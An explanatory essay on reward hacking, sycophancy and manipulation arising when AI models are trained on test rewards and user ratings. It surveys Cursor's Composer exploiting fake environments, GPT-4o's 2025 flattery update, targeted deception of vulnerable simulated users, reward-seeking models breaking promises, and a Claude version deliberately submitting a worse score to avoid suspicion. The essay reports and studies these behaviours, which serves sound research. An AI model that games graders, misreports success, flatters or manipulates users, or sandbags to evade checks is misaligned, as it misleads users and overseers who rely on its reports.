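In simulated training, a model can sometimes tell that its environment is fake and tries tricks there, Cursor's Federico Cassano says in *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview conducted and published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. A later version, Composer 2.5, found new shortcuts in tasks where automatic tests supplied the reward. According to *Cursor's Composer 2.5 Brings Smarter, More Reliable AI Coding Agents*, the model once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time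 decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third party's programming interface. Cursor's monitoring tools caught both.

The company's engineers also found the needless questions through monitoring, which weakens the claim that users expose cheating by themselves. The questions may well have annoyed users, but their annoyance didn't affect the reward until the engineers looked at the editing rate and changed the formula.

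Users can also complain only about problems they notice. Composer's users typically react within an hour of an edit. If somebody finds a security hole in the edit six months later, the edit is still labelled a success in the training data.

Even users who notice most cheating may not deter it. Suppose an agent can't do a task. If it admits this, it scores −1. If it pretends to have done the task, it scores +1 when the user is fooled and −1 when the user catches it. When users catch 90 per cent of pretences, pretending scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8 on average, which is still better than −1. For honesty to score better, a caught pretence would have to score below −1.22, or below −3 if users caught only half. But a thumbs-down counts the same whether the user is annoyed by a failure or by a lie.

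Long tasks bring back the problem of credit assignment. In describing how it trained Composer 2.5, Cursor points out that one bad tool call among hundreds barely changes the final reward. The company therefore inserts a hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the step that went wrong, and trains the model without the hint towards the probabilities it produces with it. This is much like learning from a user's next message, except that the company supplies the hint.

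### How ChatGPT became a flatterer

Many of the questions people ask ChatGPT have answers that can't be tested the way code can. When somebody asks whether to quit their job, OpenAI can observe little beyond whether they liked the answer.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The blogger Simon Willison (2025) highlighted a Reddit post by someone who had told ChatGPT about a plan to sell excrement on a stick. ChatGPT called the plan genius and recommended investing 30,000 dollars in it. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

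*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's fullest explanation of why an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT's memory, the notes it keeps about a user, sometimes made the flattery worse.

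A small shift in weights can have this effect. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 8 on the main reward and 5 on predicted thumbs, and a flattering answer scores 6 and 9:

| Weight on thumbs | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 30% | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

The flattering answer wins once the weight on thumbs ratings passes one-third. An engineer who tested an increase from 20 to 30 per cent would see the same answer win as before, as would one who tested another change of the same size on its own. Together, the two changes would make the flattering answer win. OpenAI hasn't published its weights or said how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings, so this example shows only how such changes could combine to produce flattery.

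OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The update generally did well on the company's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions.

That trial was a poor check on the training because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the product, which are much the same reactions the new reward relied on. If users like flattery, training on their ratings will produce more of it, and the result will look like an improvement in a trial that counts those ratings. Ratings also come only from people who choose to give them, but collecting them from everyone wouldn't have helped if most people enjoyed the flattery.

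Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, cites four employees who said that one candidate, known internally as HH, stood out in the trials because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. According to Slashdot's summary of the investigation, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected to the model, but managers overruled the team because users kept returning.

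OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help, but the daily return rate already measures a longer-term reaction than a thumbs-up does, and it also favoured the sycophantic model, since people can keep coming back to something that is bad for them.

The changes to testing look more useful. OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials looked good. It also planned an optional early trial for people willing to give detailed feedback. But restoring the old version didn't remove the whole problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other company leaders were already getting strange emails in March from people who believed ChatGPT understood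 them in a way nobody ever had.

### Why a slight preference for agreement grows

Users don't need to love flattery for training to produce a lot of it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training magnifies a small bias in the reward. They start from the standard result for a model that maximises a reward while staying close to its original behaviour:

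new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is the strength of the training. Suppose a user holds a false belief that the original model would agree with 20 per cent of the time, and that every answer that agrees gets 1 point more than every answer that corrects the user.

| Strength of training (β) | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 65% |
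| 3 | 83% |

The reward is equally biased in every row, so stronger training alone moves the model from usually correcting the user to usually agreeing. A similar shift happens without any training if a company has the model write many answers and shows the user the one with the highest score.

The effect of training also depends on how confident the original model was. If it would agree only 1 per cent of the time, a β of 3 raises this to about 17 per cent. Flattery should therefore grow most on questions where the model was unsure, which probably include most requests for personal advice. Agreement can grow even when agreeing answers score lower on average, if a few of them score exceptionally high and the training is strong.

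Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that endorse a false belief, just large enough to stop agreement from increasing. In the table's example, the penalty is 1 point, and the share of such answers stays at 20 per cent whatever β is. The penalty doesn't correct the flattery already present at the start. Someone must also know which beliefs are false, because penalising all agreement would teach the model to contradict people who are right. In the experiments, biased rewards were common and changed the model's behaviour in every set-up tested.

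### Manipulating only the people it works on

An assistant that flatters everybody is fairly easy to notice, but one that has information about each user can be more selective about whom it flatters. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had demonstrated this in simulation before OpenAI's update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models.

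In one of the four settings, an assistant tries to book a flight and gets an error message that the user can't see. Users tended to react badly when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through. The assistant in the Cursor example also pretended to have succeeded, but here users couldn't detect the pretence before giving feedback. In another setting, the assistant acts as a therapist for people tempted by drugs, violence or theft, and it learned to encourage them when the simulated users rewarded it for doing so. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although the model had been safe in almost all of these situations at the start.

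Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users vulnerable, while the rest gave good ratings to good advice. The assistant received a short description of each user, and the descriptions of vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the assistant. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the descriptions didn't portray vulnerable users as gullible, as long as something in them set those users apart.

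The arithmetic shows why such a small group matters. Suppose each user gives +1 for the answer they want and −1 for the other:

| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 |
| Give everyone good advice | 0.98 − 0.02 = +0.96 |
| Encourage only the vulnerable 2% | +1.00 |

Only the last policy gets the full reward. On the company's charts, approval would rise from 98 to 100 per cent, which looks like a small improvement.

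Williams and colleagues mixed in standard safety training, up to three-quarters of the data, but it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. It did improve the models' scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which could make a company think it had solved the problem. Even before that, the tests had often failed to detect the harm. The model that targeted 2 per cent of users scored no differently from the original.

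The researchers also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but the booking assistant learned behaviour that the filter missed. It stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began to talk people out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Filtering fails partly because borderline cases get through. In the therapy setting, the model could learn openly harmful behaviour from conversations that were each mild enough to pass.

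These users were all simulated, and Williams and colleagues accept that some of their reactions are implausible. For instance, users who ask whether to try something harmful for the first time, and then do it, always have a good experience. The models were also small, even for 2024. The experiment shows that a model trained this way can learn to find and exploit a vulnerable minority, but not how often a commercial assistant would do so.

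A follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the setting. The study adapted three of the settings, made half the users in each vulnerable, and trained 11 models of different sizes. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more when the same kind of advice came from a general chatbot (0.81) and in the political flattery setting (0.72).

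Eshuijs and colleagues changed the general advice setting step by step to find out why. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the disadvantage of larger models. The results came close to those of the therapy setting only when users' writing style also no longer revealed who wanted approval. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit warning that someone is vulnerable, but they are also better at detecting the tone of someone seeking approval.

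Safety training helped more here than in the earlier experiment. Two models without safety training became about as exploitative in the therapy setting as the smallest chat models, while chat models the same size as those two showed little or no harm. The training method may explain part of the difference between the experiments. Williams and colleagues collected 160 conversations at a time and trained on the ten best-rated and ten worst-rated, so one rare harmful answer could have a large influence if a user rated it highly. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five answers to the same message, and a model that almost never writes a harmful answer will rarely produce one in five tries.

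It was hard to predict which models would go wrong. Three models from one family began with no difference in how they treated vulnerable users, yet one ended up worse than the smallest models in the family. Most public safety tests didn't predict the results. A test for sycophancy predicted them in the general advice setting, but not in the therapy setting.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) cites other researchers' attempts at a remedy, which build a penalty for deception into the reward or have the model monitor itself. A penalty for deception would apply to the false booking, but it might not apply to the remark about the weather, which could be true.

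### Learning to please the grader

In each of these cases, the reward favoured a specific behaviour that nobody wanted, such as a farewell or a false confirmation. Training can also teach a model the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It differs from reward hacking because a reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour.

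Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that seeks high scores acts like a helpful one whenever helping gets the high score. To test for it, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on thousands of made-up articles, memos and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, while the other learned the reverse. The model is reward-seeking to the extent that both copies follow the grader's preference.

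The documents had to describe a grader whose preference conflicted with someone else's. In early trials, they described only one party's preference, and models often assumed that everyone else shared it, so a model that switched to double quotation marks might have been trying to please its users rather than the grader.

They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to improve ability and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the models hadn't just become more obedient to everyone. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and uncertain on the other two.

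The most striking test involved honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the opposite. The table shows how often each broke its promise:

| | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
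|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

After learning that the company's leadership demanded honesty, the late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time, about as often as before it had read any of the documents. After learning that the grader demanded honesty, it kept the promise nine times out of ten. A company that saw only the second result might conclude that its model was honest.

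Reward hacking and reward-seeking also seem to make each other more likely. Højmark and colleagues tested two open models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On one measure of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

The grader in these experiments was a program that marks code, and none of the models had learned from ordinary users' reactions. But a user who gives a thumbs-up is also a grader, and usually sees less of the work. A reward-seeking assistant trained on such ratings would have a reason to be careful about whatever it expects the user to check. Højmark and colleagues mention a case that Anthropic reported, in which a version of Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers to a task without permission. It deliberately submitted a worse solution because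 a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".
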